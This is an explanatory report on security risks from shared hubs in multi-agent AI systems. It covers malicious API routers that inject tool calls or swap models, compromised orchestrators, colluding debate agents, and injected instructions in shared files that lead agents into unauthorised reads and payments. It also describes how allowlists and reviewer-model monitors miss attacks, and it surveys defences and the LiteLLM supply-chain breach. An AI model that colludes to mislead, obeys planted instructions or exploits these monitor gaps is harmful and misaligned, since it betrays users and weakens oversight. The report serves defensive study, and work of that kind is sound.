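The sample is too small to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 18% (95% confidence interval). That range includes the 2% rate found among free routers.

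An honest router can put its customers at risk by sending requests through a compromised one. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy routers, and other people's traffic passed through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking the user. A malicious operator in the same position could have run undisguised commands on those users' machines.

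### What routers deliver to their customers

A router can also cheat its customers without attacking their computers, for example by using a cheaper model than the one they paid for. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version could answer but cheaper models often couldn't. They asked each question five times and compared each router's score with the official service's.

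Seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price scored differently from the official service by more than chance would easily explain, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst result came from a cheap router that answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. The difference between the price groups was suggestive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and the routers weren't a random sample.

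A low score doesn't prove that a router switched models, because different instructions or settings can also affect the answers. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 answered only 6 of 40 questions correctly when told to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. A router can also switch models for some answers and still pass the test. In a simulation where a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, replaced GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of the answers, the test detected the switch only 4.0% of the time.

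When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of router and model had switched between passing and failing, so a single pass is weak evidence of how a service will behave a month later.

For identical requests, five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. On one question, the official service counted 36 tokens while three routers each counted about 4,400. The routers may have added hidden instructions or simply inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that router charged for the extra tokens.

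They found no confirmed injections in 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests. This doesn't contradict the April study. If 2.1% of routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such router about 65% of the time:

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65

Wu and colleagues also used routers with English-language websites and sent isolated requests, without the credentials or long sessions that might trigger an attack. Four routers did return calls to a dummy tool that the request had explicitly forbidden, though no such calls appeared in the second round. An agent's own software should still reject forbidden calls and not rely on the router or the model to respect the restriction.

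### Coding agents connected to a malicious router

Liu and colleagues showed that altered tool calls reach popular coding agents in a valid form, but didn't measure whether the agents would run them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July with a simulated malicious router and four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls and inserted each into three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

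None of the agents' own settings blocked any harmful calls, even those that should have been safer. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it relies on an instruction to the model, so it doesn't stop a call that the router adds afterwards. Some agents can ask a model to review actions automatically, but that request also passes through the router.

Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode because it involves repeated decisions by a person, and they used only three tasks, so the 0% result doesn't show that human approval is useless. Users would still have had little reason to suspect a problem from the finished work. In tests of Claude Code with four models, the attack lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

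Extra checks on the user's computer helped somewhat. An allowlist, for example, blocks commands that use unapproved internet domains or software packages. In Liu and colleagues' artificial test, this stopped all 1,000 attacks and blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the allowlist could get past it every time. In Fu and colleagues' tests, an allowlist stopped only 31% to 44% of harmful calls, probably because many of the attacks, such as adding a bug to a file, involved no outside domain or package.

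A separate model that reviewed the agent's actions stopped 39% to 64% of harmful calls, depending on the reviewer and the type of attack. File edits, which made up 49 of the 400 attacks, never triggered a review, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed about 12% of the attacks. Between 9% and 53% of the calls that reviewers blocked were harmless. Fu and colleagues connected the reviewers directly to model providers so that the router couldn't change their verdicts. A developer with direct access could often use it for the agent too and do without the router.

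Neither check prevents a router from copying passwords from the traffic. Users can reduce that risk by keeping secrets out of anything the agent reads.

### Signed responses, attested routers and direct connections

Three approaches provide stronger evidence than checks on the user's computer:

| Approach | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response signed by the provider | Someone with the provider's key approved the signed content | The content may be harmful, and the router can still read unencrypted requests | Provider and user |
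| Router in attested hardware | The router is running a particular program | The program or hardware may have flaws, and the operator can see message sizes and timing | Router operator and user |
| Direct connection | The agent has reached a server with a valid certificate for the provider's domain | The provider may be dishonest, and the user loses the benefits of a router | User |

Luo and colleagues' system for signed responses, sign-c, has a gateway in front of the model and a small program beside the agent. For each response, the gateway signs:

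*b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*)))

Here, *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request and *c* contains the tool calls. The function κ puts the content into a standard form, and *H* computes a short fingerprint of it. The program beside the agent recalculates *b* from what it sent and received, and blocks the tool call if anything differs. Including the request and turn prevents a router from reusing an old signed response.

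The standard form, like the one for agent cards, keeps the signature valid when an honest router rearranges fields or changes spacing. A malicious router could remove the signature, so the user's software needs to know in advance which providers always sign. It must get that information and the providers' public keys from a source the router doesn't control.

In tests on a popular open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and increased response time by only 0.0167%. When the router attacked, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 still completed about 81% of its tasks, compared with 87% without an attack. The main obstacle is adoption, because Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves, and users can't get the same protection until model providers offer it. Wu and colleagues note that the ordinary router services they tested didn't support such signatures.

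Guan's AEX proposal would sign the complete response, including its text, and let trusted intermediaries add signed records of any changes they make. Guan notes that even when a response is signed, the answer may be false, the provider may have used hidden instructions, and a different version of the model may have produced it. An impostor can also sign responses with its own key, as it can with agent cards.

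A draft published through the IETF tries to address both impostors and altered responses. Each provider would have an entry in a signed register that lists its authorised endpoints and public keys. Each provider would also publish a record under its own domain showing whether it signs every response, so a missing signature would be noticeable. However, the signature would cover the exact bytes of a response, so even harmless reformatting by a router would probably invalidate it. The draft has not been adopted as a standard.

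Attested hardware takes a different approach, by preventing the router's operator from seeing the traffic. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router called AEGIS that handles messages inside an enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or change. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code. The user, or someone the user trusts, reviews it and calculates the fingerprint of the resulting program.
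2. At the start of a session, the hardware produces a signed statement with the fingerprint of the program that is actually running.
3. Software on the user's computer compares the fingerprints and sends nothing if they differ.
4. The enclave passes the request to a provider from a fixed list and returns the response unchanged. Billing and account selection stay outside, where the operator can manage them without reading the messages.

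AEGIS blocked every attack that Xie and colleagues reproduced from the April study, including the theft of secrets, which signed responses alone don't prevent. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2 milliseconds more than the same router added without an enclave. Model providers don't have to change anything. But a dishonest operator has no reason to adopt AEGIS, so it protects only users who refuse to use routers without it.

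Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. AEGIS keeps the sensitive part to 851 lines of code so that people can review it. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a small test version, and one coding agent found eight of them while another found all ten. That is encouraging, but a malicious author would hide a flaw more carefully. AEGIS also doesn't disguise the sizes and timing of encrypted messages, which can reveal some of their content.

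A direct connection is the simplest choice for an agent that handles payments or private data, because it removes the router and needs no new technology. It still depends on name servers and certificate authorities, and it isn't available to everyone. Some developers run their own router instead, which removes the outside operator, but the software can still be compromised, as the LiteLLM router was in March 2026.

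### When the intermediary writes the answer

A provider's signature can expose a dishonest router because the router is supposed to pass on the provider's answer. A mediator writes its own recommendations, so there is no original to compare them with, and its signature proves only that it sent them. Attested hardware could show that the mediator follows a published procedure, but its recommendations would still be wrong if the information behind them was false.

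A mediator or orchestrator can make its decisions easier to check by passing on signed evidence. If the hotel agent signs its price of €410, the payment agent can compare that price with the amount the orchestrator tells it to pay. This would reveal an inflated price, but not that the orchestrator had ignored a cheaper hotel, because the payment agent never sees the offers the orchestrator leaves out.

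## How one compromised hub misleads many honest agents

Game theory gives an exact condition for following a mediator's recommendation to be sensible. The same condition explains why agents may keep following a mediator after an attacker takes it over.

### When it makes sense to obey

The mathematician Robert Aumann described this kind of arrangement in 1974 and called it a correlated equilibrium. It works as follows:

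1. The mediator has a rule, π, that gives every possible combination of actions a probability. All the agents know π.
2. The mediator draws one combination at random according to π.
3. It tells each agent that agent's own part of the combination and nothing about the other parts.
4. Each agent decides whether to follow its recommendation.

Let *a*ᵢ be the action the mediator recommends to agent *i*, *a*₋ᵢ the actions it recommends to everyone else, and *u*ᵢ agent *i*'s payoff. Agent *i* does best to obey if, for every alternative action *b*ᵢ:

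Σ π(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) × [*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over every *a*₋ᵢ, each a combination of recommendations the mediator might have given the other agents. The bracketed term is what agent *i* gains by obeying instead of switching to *b*ᵢ, and π weights each case by its probability. If the condition holds for every agent and every recommendation, no agent can gain by being the only one to disobey.

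This scheme is vulnerable because an agent never sees π. It sees one recommendation and infers the rest from what it believes about the mediator. If an attacker takes over the mediator and draws recommendations from a different distribution, the agents still calculate with the old π and conclude that obeying is best.

Language models don't do this calculation before they act, so the condition can't predict how often they will obey. But it shows that an agent can reason correctly and still do what the attacker wants.

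### A traffic light that shows green to both drivers

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. Each driver's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| | The other driver stops | The other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | −10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

An honest light shows green to exactly one driver, chosen by a fair coin toss. A driver with a green light knows that the other has a red one, so he gets 1 for going and 0 for stopping. A driver with a red light gets 0 for stopping and would lose 10 by going. The sums in Aumann's condition are ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 for green and ½ × (0 + 10) = 5 for red. Both are positive, so both drivers obey, and each gets an average of 0.5 per crossing.

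A compromised light shows green to both drivers. Each does the same calculation as before, expects to gain 1, and loses 10. Neither has made a mistake. Seeing green isn't suspicious, because an honest light shows it to each driver half the time. The drivers would discover the problem if they compared their lights, but they use a light to avoid having to consult each other.

A little suspicion doesn't help much. If a driver with a green light thinks there is a probability ε that the other driver also has one, going pays on average:

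(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−10) = 1 − 11ε

This is positive as long as ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose the light shows green to both drivers at a random 1 in 21 crossings and works properly the rest of the time. The chance that a green light is a bad one is then 1/11. The average payoff is zero, so the light is worthless to the drivers, but neither would gain by ignoring it. Agents can therefore know exactly how often a hub misleads them and still have no reason to stop following it.

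The threshold depends on how much the agent could lose. If it would lose 1,000 in a collision instead of 10, stopping would be the better choice at a suspicion of about 0.1%. So a payment agent should need much less reason to refuse an instruction than an agent that compares hotel rooms.

### A hundred separate failures or one shared one

Averages hide much of the risk of a hub. Suppose that 100 agents each fail with probability 1%, independently of one another. In a second system, the agents themselves are reliable but all depend on one hub, which fails with probability 1% and causes all 100 to fail with it. Both systems have one failure on average, but otherwise they are very different:

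| | Independent agents | Shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 8 in 100 million | 1% |

Ten or more failures at once are about 130,000 times as likely with the hub as with independent agents. Even if the hub failed 100 times less often, at a rate of 0.01%, they would still be about 1,300 times as likely.

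The system with the hub also looks safer in testing. A developer who ran it 50 times would have about a 61% chance of never seeing the hub fail. A developer who tested the independent agents would probably see a failure within the first few runs.

Real systems fall between these two cases. Agents that use the same model tend to have the same weaknesses, so their failures aren't independent even without a hub. A fixed 1% also describes attackers poorly, because they can choose what to attack. Someone who would otherwise have to break into 100 agents has a good reason to concentrate on the one component those agents share.

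### Colluding agents in a debate

Experiments on multi-agent debate allow a comparison between corrupt agents and a corrupt hub. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, a benchmark released in September, used five debating agents and an orchestrator:

1. The orchestrator sends the task to all five agents, and each proposes an answer with reasons and evidence.
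2. Each agent reads the other four answers and submits a revised one.
3. The orchestrator reads the revised answers and decides on the output. It is the only one allowed to change files, send emails or make payments.

The benchmark has 3,958 test cases based on 356 tasks and covers six kinds of attack. All agents ran on GPT-4o unless stated otherwise. For attacks on accuracy, the success rate is the share of questions that the system answered correctly without the attack and wrongly with it.

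In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions of one, two or three agents. In the first version, these corrupt agents all argued for the same wrong answer. In the second, each chose its own wrong answer, and in the third, each told different things to different agents.

| Corrupt agents | Same wrong answer | Separate wrong answers | Different stories to different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
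| 1 of 5 | 14.81% | 7.55% | Not tested |
| 2 of 5 | 16.98% | 11.32% | Not tested |
| 3 of 5 | 28.30% | 11.32% | 5.66% |

Three colluding agents form a majority, so it is surprising that they changed only 28.30% of the correct answers. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 53 questions, 15 of which changed, and the true rate could plausibly be about 18% to 42%. The first row also shows that the columns differ in more than coordination. A single corrupt agent has nobody to collude with, but the two versions still gave 14.81% and 7.55%. That difference must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

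In all these tests, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the damage therefore happened in the last step, when the orchestrator had to choose between conflicting reports.

In one example, the agents had to name the film that had earned the most worldwide, according to a 2024 table. The two honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*, while the three colluding agents insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. By the end of the debate, the honest agents had become unsure of their answer, though they hadn't switched to *Endgame*. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the agreement of three agents. Longer debates didn't help. The attack succeeded 26.92% of the time after two rounds and 33.33% after three.

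Collusion succeeded much less often with newer models. With three colluding agents, the success rate fell to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure corresponds to 2 of 61 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The corrupt agents also ran on the newer models, so some of the improvement may come from corrupt agents following the attacker's instructions less faithfully, rather than from better judgement by the others.

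Debate gave much less protection against unauthorised actions. When the corrupt agents were instructed to read a file that the task didn't allow, an unauthorised action occurred in every run. When they were instructed to make unauthorised changes, one occurred in 96% of runs. The orchestrator can choose the right answer over a wrong one, but a single agent can open a forbidden file without anyone's agreement.

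### A compromised orchestrator

Liu and colleagues also added malicious instructions to the orchestrator. It then gave the attacker's answer to every question that the system had previously answered correctly, and unauthorised actions occurred in every run. In the version meant to waste money, the median run used 81% more tokens than normal.

The perfect score on accuracy follows almost directly from the design. The malicious instructions told the orchestrator to ignore the agents' final answers and return a particular wrong one. The user sees only what the orchestrator returns, so it would make no difference if all five agents were honest and correct. The test confirms that GPT-4o complied every time, but it provides no evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which Liu and colleagues tested only with colluding agents. A newer model might refuse such instructions, but this wouldn't help if the attacker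 controlled the orchestrator's software and could replace its output directly.

The unauthorised reads are closer to the traffic light case. The compromised orchestrator told the debating agents to open a file outside the task, and in every run at least one honest agent did so. To the agent, the instruction was part of its assignment. A run counts the same whether one agent obeys or all five do, so the result doesn't show how many honest agents a compromised orchestrator typically misleads.

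### When debate absorbs an attack and when it amplifies one

For attacks that can also hit an agent working alone, Liu and colleagues calculated an amplification factor:

amplification factor = effect on the debate / effect on a single agent

The debate absorbs an attack if the factor is below 1 and amplifies it if the factor is above 1. The table shows some of the results, with the single-agent rates calculated from the other two columns.

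| Attack | What counts as success | Debate | Single agent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents in an agent's database | Wrong answer to a factual question | 60% | 82% | 0.74 |
| Instructions in a tool description | Wrong answer to a factual question | 49% | 56% | 0.87 |
| Instructions in a shared file to read something else | Unauthorised action | 96% | 50% | 1.93 |
| Instructions in a shared file to change something | Unauthorised action | 79% | 64% | 1.22 |

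Liu and colleagues think debate withstood attacks on accuracy because the orchestrator could compare the answers and the evidence behind them. In one case, three of the five agents had false documents about who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, and these agents named John Clarke. The two agents with clean documents correctly named John Clauser. The orchestrator decided that the claims about Clarke lacked reliable sources and returned the right answer. An agent working alone with the same false documents got it wrong.

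That comparison favours debate, because two of the five agents had clean documents and the single agent had none. Debate can correct an error only if some participants have better information. An attacker who corrupts a source they all use removes this advantage.

The shared file is one such source. In one banking task, the user asked only for an address update. In the file, the attacker told agents to read an old bill, a genuine document with a request for payment, but didn't tell them to pay it. An agent working alone read the bill and then updated the address as asked. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended paying the bill. After one round, they had persuaded the other three to recommend it too, and the orchestrator sent 98.70 to the account on the bill.

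Some other figures on unauthorised actions are harder to interpret. When false documents targeted the answer to a factual question, debates produced unauthorised actions in 36% of cases and single agents in none. But in some runs under other attacks, the unauthorised action was only the orchestrator saving its analysis or answer to a file. Liu and colleagues don't give the rate for debates without an attack, so the orchestrator may often create files for reasons that have little to do with the attacker. Debate also didn't amplify every attack. When a tool description contained instructions to make an unauthorised change, agents did so in 58% of debates, compared with 100% of single-agent runs.

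Whenever the debate withstood an attack, it relied on an honest orchestrator to make the final comparison. The orchestrator gives a debate most of its resistance to corrupt agents, so a compromised orchestrator can remove that resistance completely.

### Whether a hierarchy concentrates risk at the top

Earlier research seemed to support using hierarchies. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing systems after making one agent in each faulty. The tests covered programming, maths, translation and text evaluation, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

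| Structure | How it works | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent reviews work from several others | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and for both ways of introducing errors. The exact size of the hierarchy's drop is less clear, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one.

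In the main experiment, however, the faulty agent in both hierarchical systems was a worker, such as a debater. The higher-level agent, a judge or critic that produced the final result, was always honest. The 5.5% drop therefore measures only the effect of a faulty worker, not of a faulty higher-level agent.

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues compared faulty workers with faulty agents that hand out the work. On 164 programming problems, one system scored 29.3 with a faulty worker and 25.3 with a faulty task-giver, and another scored 26.8 and 22.0. Both systems did worse with a faulty task-giver, as expected, but each difference amounts to only seven or eight problems and could be chance. Neither system was hierarchical.

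*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how a false claim spreads through groups of agents connected in different ways. Each group had six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which defended wrong answers. The other five answered a question, then repeatedly revised their answers after reading what their neighbours had written. The table shows the accuracy of these five honest agents. The attacker's position is deduced from the paper's centrality scores, which measure how well connected the attacker is.

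| Structure | Attacker's position | Facts, first answer | Facts, final answer | Common sense, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | At one end | 93.46% | 84.18% | 65.35% |
| Everyone connected | Same as everyone else's | 94.12% | 80.39% | 58.27% |
| Ring | Same as everyone else's | 93.86% | 78.17% | 61.42% |
| Tree | At the top | 93.86% | 75.03% | 57.48% |
| Star | At the centre | 95.03% | 66.80% | 53.54% |

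Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected groups are more vulnerable. That doesn't fit the facts test very well, because the fully connected group did better than the ring, the tree and the star. The attacker's position fits the results better. On both kinds of question, accuracy was lowest in the star and the tree, where the attacker was at the centre or the top, and highest in the chain, where the attacker was at one end. The star may therefore have done badly because the attacker occupied its hub, rather than because stars are unsafe in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the test with the attacker at the edge of the star.

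The effect also depended on how easily the honest agents could recognise the falsehood. On maths problems, the five structures ended within three percentage points of one another. Crude stereotypes barely spread, and honest agents rejected them almost every time. A hub does the most damage with plausible claims that the other agents can't easily verify.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, an April 2026 study of newer models, found no ranking of structures that held for every model. With Qwen3-VL, the star had the highest rate of harm, at 37%, compared with 20–21% for a chain or a mesh. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mesh was worst, at 36%. With GPT-5.4, the rate was at most 3% in every structure. Developers therefore can't assume that a structure that was safe with one model will be safe with another.

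The evidence still suggests that a hierarchy that copes well with faulty workers concentrates risk at the top. MADBench gives the clearest comparison, because the same system lost 14.81% of its correct answers to one corrupt agent and 100% to a corrupt orchestrator. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to compromise any one of the six components. The orchestrator's share of the resulting wrong answers would be:

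1 / (1 + 5 × 0.1481) ≈ 57%

One component in six would thus account for more than half of the damage. In reality, the components aren't equally likely to be compromised. An orchestrator that reads no outside text may be harder to reach than its workers, and a company can protect one component more carefully than six. A hierarchy is a reasonable choice only if the company protects the orchestrator better than the workers.

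Adding a supervisor can create another hub. Huang and colleagues tried an extra agent that read every message and corrected errors. When agents were also told to challenge one another, one system recovered 96.4% of the performance it had lost. But an attacker who took over the extra agent could rewrite every message and do as much damage as by taking over the orchestrator.

### The LiteLLM compromise

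In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source program that developers run as a router or build into their own software to reach models from many companies. The attack shows how far one shared component can spread harm, although the harm in this case was theft, not bad advice.

The maintainers' account is in Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer. They believe the attack happened like this:

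1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software.
2. LiteLLM's release system hadn't pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran the compromised one.
3. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where it could read the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions.
4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used those credentials to publish version 1.82.7 on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.

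CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), a government advisory, describes the same malware campaign in several other open-source projects and attributes it to a group called TeamPCP.

The two versions appeared under the genuine project's name and contained a program that searched for secrets and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the program looked for login keys, database passwords and cloud service credentials.

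Accounts of the scale differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| A count by Daniel Hnyk | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

Hnyk's count comes from *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), and the last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). None of these numbers is a count of victims. PyPI's two figures are at least consistent with each other. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 119,000 downloads would take about 70 minutes even if every one fetched a compromised version, so they are hard to fit into 40 minutes.

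Many of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on it, 88% of which would have accepted the compromised versions. Someone who installed an agent toolkit that morning could have received the malware with it. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, and LiteLLM reports that customers who used the image were safe. PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new version, which would also have kept out the malware here.

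One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. Mercor confirmed a major data breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and said it was one of thousands of affected companies (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

Neither LiteLLM's maintainers nor PyPI reports that the attackers changed any model's answers. The incident is strong evidence that one shared component can expose many systems within hours, but it isn't a case of a hub misleading honest agents. It could have become one, because some of the malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that works as a router, and a compromised router can alter the answers that pass through it.

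The difference affects how a company should recover. After credentials are stolen, it can replace every password and key that the malware could have reached, as LiteLLM advised. But new passwords don't undo a payment or booking that an agent made on false advice. If a router had altered answers for two and a half hours, each customer would have to check every decision its agents made during that time against information that hadn't passed through the router.

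## Limiting the damage when a shared component fails

A company can screen agent cards, check signatures and pin its tools to fixed versions, and still depend on a registry or orchestrator that an attacker has taken over. Some defences assume this has already happened. They let agents compare what a hub has told each of them, limit the harm a deceived agent can do, or help a company cut off a compromised component sooner.

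### Agreement among participants that lie

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who communicate only by messenger and have to agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability to reach agreement even when some participants lie, including by telling different things to different people. A solution has to meet two conditions:

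1. All the honest participants act on the same instruction.
2. If the participant who gives the instruction is honest, the others act on the instruction it gave.

Three participants can't guarantee agreement if one of them might be lying. Suppose the orchestrator in the Lisbon booking tells the flight agent to book for Thursday, but the hotel agent reports that the orchestrator said Friday. The flight agent can't tell whether the orchestrator gave two dates or the hotel agent is lying. Because the orchestrator may be honest, the flight agent has to follow it. The hotel agent has to do the same, so if the orchestrator did give two dates, the bookings won't match.

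Adding a payment agent solves the problem:

1. The orchestrator sends the date to all three agents.
2. Each agent tells the other two which date it received.
3. Each agent takes the majority of the three dates it now has. If there is no majority, it uses an agreed default, such as booking nothing.

If one of the three agents lies, each of the other two still has two correct dates out of three. If the orchestrator lies, the three honest agents all hold the same three dates and reach the same result.

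In general, a system without signatures needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* liars, so two liars require seven participants and three require ten. The original method also needs many messages, with the last round alone taking 6 for four participants, 120 for seven and 3,024 for ten. Later methods need far fewer.

If signatures can't be forged, the honest participants can agree despite any number of liars, because two different dates signed by the same orchestrator show that it lied. Systems that run over the internet usually keep the 3*f* + 1 rule anyway, because messages can arrive late and nobody can tell a slow participant from one that will never reply.

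Even with these safeguards, agents can agree on a wrong answer. If the orchestrator sends the same wrong date to every agent, they will agree on it immediately. Lamport and colleagues noted that their solution guarantees only that all participants use the same input. For important inputs, they recommended several separate sources, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

### Language models as participants

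Language models are not very good at reaching agreement, even when none of them lies. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents 50 rounds to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of two small Qwen3 models and 15.8% for the smaller.

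Warning the larger model that liars might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. When the researchers added liars, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely got the group to accept an invalid number. Current models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use a language model to run the agreement procedure, because ordinary software can do that while the model supplies its own answer.

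The classical limit applies to information that only one participant has, such as the date an orchestrator chose. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents solving school maths problems maintained consensus with up to six malicious participants out of seven. This doesn't contradict the limit, because an agent can solve a maths problem by itself and ignore six wrong answers.

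*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and says the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of such agents, because their outputs vary at random and the number of compromised agents can change. Random variation matters when agents compare free text, since two honest agents may word the same answer differently, but it matters much less when they compare a date or an account number. A change in the number of compromised agents is a problem in any system, because the guarantee fails once more than *f* participants lie.

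### Three votes and one shared source

A majority vote can correct mistakes as well as lies, but only if the voters don't all make the same mistake. Suppose three agents check a hotel's price and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. If wrong agents always give the same wrong price, the majority is wrong when at least two agents are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote is therefore wrong 0.725% of the time, about a seventh as often as one agent. Now suppose all three get the price from one registry, which misleads all of them 3% of the time:

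0.03 + 0.97 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.037

The error rate rises to about 3.7%, and most of it comes from the registry. Adding voters barely helps:

| Setup | Wrong result |
|---|---|
| One agent, one source | 7.85% |
| Three agents, one shared source | 3.70% |
| Five agents, one shared source | 3.11% |
| Three agents, each with its own independent source | 1.75% |

Even a thousand agents couldn't get below 3% with the shared source. Three agents with separate sources do better, although each source is just as unreliable as the shared one.

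Real models also make the same mistakes without sharing a source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

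The results for code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that voting gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have produced. Combining different models helped more than running one model several times, but no combination beat the best single model.

Buying models from different companies is a reasonable start, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

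Redundant agents need to have independent causes of failure. Three agents give little protection if they all use the same registry, router or mistaken instructions. Developers should measure how often the agents fail together, and measure again whenever one of the models changes.

### Whether to verify agents centrally

A vetted registry can exclude bad entries that individual users would struggle to recognise. It checks each publisher once and can remove an entry for everyone. But its users all come to depend on it, and anyone who takes it over can approve anything.

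*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested this with SAGA, a research system built around a central Provider. The Provider records who owns each agent and enforces the owner's rules about which agents may contact it. An approved agent gets the other agent's contact details and a one-time key, which the two agents use to create an access token. The token expires after a set time or number of requests.

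The researchers carried out 16 attacks from a compromised Provider. It could register users without checking who they were, let blocked agents through, or leak personal data. It could also discard an owner's order to revoke an agent while confirming that it had carried out the order. They then tested three defences:

| Defence | How it works | Requests handled, compared with no defence | Main weakness |
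|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine-tolerant copies | Several copies of the Provider must agree on each operation | About 1% | Any copy can still leak data |
| Monitoring | A separate program compares requests with changes to the database | About 95% | Someone has to run the monitor honestly |
| Auditing | Users send test requests whose correct answers they know | About 85% | It can miss attacks on selected victims |

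The first defence adds a tolerable delay. Arranging contact between two agents took 2.45 seconds instead of 0.32, while the agents' models spent 8 to 34 seconds on each task. The loss of capacity is much harder to accept, because a busy registry would need roughly a hundred times the equipment. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru suggest reserving this protection for the most sensitive agents. When one of the registry's ten parts was protected this way, the average delay was 0.63 seconds.

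The copies also have to be independent. If one administrator can log in to all four, an attacker who steals that administrator's password controls all four. Even copies that no attacker controls will all list a malicious tool if they rely on the same flawed review that approved it.

Other researchers would rather have no central authority. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, note that agents from different organisations don't share an identity provider or audit system. They propose recording identities, permissions and past actions on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together so that none can secretly rewrite it. They accept that a ledger can't establish whether information is true or a tool is safe.

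Decentralised designs can also have hidden weak points. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru describe one agent directory that has no central operator but doesn't account for compromised members, and another design that still relies on a trusted name service.

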